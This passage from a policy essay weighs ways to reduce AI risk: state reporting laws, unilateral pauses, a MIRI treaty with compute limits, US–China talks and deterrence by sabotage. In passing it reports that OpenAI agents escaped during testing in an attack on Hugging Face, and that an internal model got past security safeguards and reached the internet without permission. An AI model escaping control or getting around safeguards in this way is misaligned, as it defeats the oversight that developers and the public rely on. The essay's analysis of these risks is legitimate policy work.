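American states have mostly chosen lighter rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report such an incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

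The federal government has not gone as far. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to their most advanced models before release. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, notes that the order centres on cybersecurity and rejects mandatory licensing.

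Testing before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents escaped during the company's own tests. State reporting laws are better suited to that kind of event, since critical incidents under SB 53 include theft of weights and loss of control. But the attack lasted several days, so a report filed on day 15 would arrive after it had ended, though regulators and other companies could still learn from it.

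Alexander estimated that testing and reporting would cost about 1% as much as training, so *b* is close to zero. The laws do little to reduce extinction-level risk directly, because none of them lets an official stop a dangerous training run. They help more by providing information, which makes a timely warning more likely. They also create a risk of false comfort, because a company can comply fully and still be unsafe. Congress might also replace the state laws with something weaker. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz, who usually finds him too optimistic, agrees.

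Caution may also help a company compete for staff, which would support the view that safety and competitiveness conflict less than some people assume. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example also draws others into the race to superintelligence, and that a company could set the same example from second place. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of recruiting, which is weak evidence of how China would respond.

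The argument that most restrictions help whoever ignores them is a serious objection to stopping development. In June Anthropic itself warned that a slowdown by one party could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). The argument is a weak objection to publishing a safety policy, because a rule that delays a company by a few days cannot give a rival a lead of months.

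### Should one side pause first?

Companies had begun to slow their own AI development by the end of 2026. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called Anthropic's delay a precaution, not a response to an incident, and that both companies admit slowing down weakens their competitive position.

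These delays are far shorter than what some activists want. The 1,134 AI employees who wrote to the US government in July did not ask for a pause (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), published in October, defends one response to that pressure. Scott Alexander borrows the letters of the AI Futures Project's plans but groups them more broadly. His Plan A is a global pause, ideally lasting decades. In his Plan C, for a world where the race continues, the most safety-minded companies stay as far ahead as they can, then pause together just before superintelligence and use their joint lead to work on alignment. They release a system at the last moment before a careless competitor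 would overtake them. Waiting that long lets them study AIs that are almost superintelligent and get help from them.

He prefers Plan A but thinks people should keep Plan C ready. He argues against a position he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He defines it as the view that safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect others to keep racing, that their employees should resign, and that a safety-minded country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress whatever China does. People who hold this view have no plan for what happens if the race continues. If they remove the careful companies but fail to stop the rest, the careless ones will lead.

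Three days later, AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of the idea. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped capabilities research. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that fits everyone, and invites other companies and governments to improve the definition over time. Its staff move to alignment and products instead of losing their jobs. If nobody else pauses, the company starts training again.

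Much of the disagreement disappears once a pause has that exit. Neither man wants the careful companies to stop permanently while others race. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which Alexander ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second.

Alexander and Irving still disagree about some of the evidence. Alexander's case depends on the race continuing after a careful company stops, while Irving thinks a company could find out whether it would by stopping. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic only slightly support Irving's view. Anthropic's delay came two months after OpenAI's, but each company gave its own reasons, and no Chinese company is known to have followed.

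They also disagree about what motivates companies. Irving argues that getting a company to promise to pause if others do is no easier than getting it to pause alone, because the promise obliges executives to act on ambiguous evidence about what competitors are doing and why, which they rarely do. He has a point, but his own plan has the same problem at the end, when executives must decide whether enough others have joined.

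On strategy, the question is when to spend the lead. Irving would risk some of it early to find out whether others will stop. Alexander would save it for the last months before superintelligence, when he expects research to be most productive. A rough calculation shows how the two views could be compared. Suppose the leader pauses for two months. If others follow, extinction-level risk falls by *g* percentage points. If they don't, the leader resumes with a smaller lead, and the safety work it can no longer fit in later raises the risk by *d* points. Considering extinction alone, the trial is worthwhile if

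Chance that others follow > *d* ÷ (*d* + *g*)

If the rival keeps moving at 80% of the leader's usual speed, a two-month pause shortens the leader's lead by 1.6 months. If a mutual pause would remove 20 points of risk and each lost month of lead adds 1 point, the trial needs only a 7% chance of success to be worthwhile. If each lost month adds 5 points, because near-superintelligent AIs would do so much of the work, it needs 29%. So someone can accept Alexander's view of the final months and still favour Irving's trial, if they think competitors are fairly likely to follow. The case for the trial is weaker for a company only two months ahead of a competitor, since the pause could use up its whole lead.

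Critics have also attacked Plan C itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) argues that it amounts to an open race for dominance, because both sides in a conflict usually believe they are the good ones, and a rival that watches a company accelerate cannot see its plan to stop later. He would prefer rules that still work well when everybody follows them. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a global pause may fail and that a good fallback matters, and calls this Alexander's best point. But he expects that people who resign and explain why would, on balance, help both plans. A careful company might lose staff it needs, but its remaining leaders, and the politicians who could bind its competitors, might take the danger more seriously.

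A pause can also last too long. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* divides past moratoriums on technologies into those that people soon lifted, such as the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974, and those that lawmakers turned into indefinite bans. It warns that a general campaign for a pause could lead to an indefinite ban. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, finds this fear strange. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares it to the fear of a burning man who won't let anyone put out the fire in case he can never get warm again. She thinks people will not forget about AI if it is as useful as they expect. An exit condition like Irving's removes much of the worry for a company's own pause, but a treaty would be harder to leave.

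### What a treaty could verify

The most complete draft agreement for a global halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, another developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

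The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations, known as FLOP, that go into training a model:

- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², they can do as they like.

Recent national proposals and standards start to treat a model as "frontier", and to require extra scrutiny, at around 10²⁶ FLOP. MIRI's ban would begin at a hundredth of that. DeepSeek used about four times MIRI's proposed limit to train R1, the model that drew wide attention in January 2025. People could keep using existing models under the ban.

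To enforce the limit, coalition members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the few factories that make them, and ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report whether a chip was training a new model or running an existing one.

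A hidden cluster at the rule's 16-chip threshold poses little danger by itself. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps half that in a real training run, so sixteen of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But 1,600 hidden chips, worth about $50 million, would reach that total in two weeks and could match the scale of R1's training in about two months. Inspectors therefore have to find almost every warehouse of chips, though not every chip. New chips are much easier to account for than the ones companies bought before the treaty, some of which smugglers have already moved.

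Verification works even less well against better algorithms. A new training method might let a developer build something dangerous with fewer than 10²⁴ operations, and a researcher can work on such a method with pen and paper and a few chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well, modeling the rules on government controls over nuclear and chemical weapons work. Informants and intelligence agencies might expose a large secret team, but probably not a few people working alone. Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because many companies now improve a model by having it attempt problems and learn from the results, and much of that work looks the same as ordinary use.

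An agreement that held would cut extinction-level risk by more than any other measure here. Its effect on strategic loss is mixed. Neither side could win a race to superintelligence, but Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its technological lead. They list other drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, leaks of sensitive information through inspections and some new openings for authoritarian rule, which they think are smaller than those on the present path. A secret programme is the gravest new risk, because the side that kept the treaty would have the least warning. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the draft has no political support yet.

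### Where the talks between the United States and China stand

The US and China have so far agreed on much less. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. After a summit in September, the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

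Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account called for AI to stay "always under human control". Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

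None of these measures limits how fast either country develops AI, and neither side has accepted inspections. The channel for reporting AI incidents is still valuable, because both countries can use it without giving up any lead, and it could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI for a deliberate attack. Either government could also send false reassurances through it, so each would have to check what the other reported.

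Chinese opinion may leave more room for a slowdown than official statements suggest. Sheehan and Zhuang found that many people in China's technology and policy circles were sceptical of a slowdown without rejecting it. Some doubted Amodei's motives and others doubted that the plan could work. In private conversations, a few influential people said they were increasingly worried about the risks and interested in slowing down. This is thin evidence about what Xi would sign, but it suggests that American officials would get further by presenting safety proposals separately from plans to contain China.

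### Deterrence by sabotage

If countries can't agree to stop, each could threaten to stop the others by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival about to gain overwhelming power through AI has strong reasons to prevent it, whether it fears that the rival will win or that the rival will lose control of the AI. It can begin with spying and covert sabotage of training runs, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Every government knows this, so the threat should deter them all from making a bid for dominance.

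The three think this already describes the leading states' position. They want governments to make it more stable by spelling out how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and opening projects to more inspection so that nobody attacks by mistake.

If the threat works, it lowers both risks at once, because neither a careless project nor a dominant rival reaches superintelligence. But it works only if each side can see the other's progress. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that this is much harder than the theory assumes. A state that watches chips and data centres can miss a breakthrough in algorithms, or mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one. David Abecassis, who later helped write MIRI's treaty, objected in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states lack clear red lines and might have too little time to respond once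 AI began to automate its own development. Rendall and colleagues' doubts about attacks on a rival's programme apply here too.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the critics that deterrence has never needed certainty, and that a state can start with limited sabotage instead of waiting for one decisive strike. The point about certainty is true of nuclear deterrence to some extent. But a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state sabotaging an AI project would have to strike first, based on a guess about software.

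Suppose the threat of sabotage lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 3 percentage points and raises the chance of a major war by 2 points. If the war were five times as bad as a strategic loss, the break-even ratio would be 10/3, or about 3.3. If the war went nuclear and were 50 times as bad, the ratio would be about 33, and the policy would reduce one catastrophic risk by raising another. Better security for data centres also makes sabotage harder, so a government that pursues both security and the sabotage policy has to decide whether it wants rivals to be able to sabotage its own AI. Inspection would help with either policy, and it looks like the most useful part of the sabotage proposal even to someone who rejects the threats.

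### The measures compared

| Measure | Extinction-level risk | Strategic loss | Main new risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security for model weights | Lower if thieves would be less careful | Lower | Slower research, less outside scrutiny |
| Export controls on chips | Lower if the leader spends its lead on safety | Lower | Less chance of Chinese cooperation |
| Cap on research computing | Lower if companies use the time | Little change while the lead is large | Research disguised as deployment |
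| State reporting and audit laws | Slightly lower | Almost unchanged | False comfort |
| Voluntary federal testing | Slightly lower, mainly for cyber risks | Almost unchanged | Misses accidents before release |
| Unilateral pause with an exit | Lower if others follow, otherwise possibly higher | Somewhat higher | Lost lead when safety work matters most |
| Unilateral pause without an exit | Higher if a careless rival takes over | Much higher | The most cautious developers drop out |
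| Verified US–China treaty | Much lower while it holds | Mixed, since the US gives up its lead | Secret programmes |
| US–China incident channel | Slightly lower | Almost unchanged | False reports |
| Threat of sabotage | Lower if each side can see the other's progress | Lower if the threat works | War |
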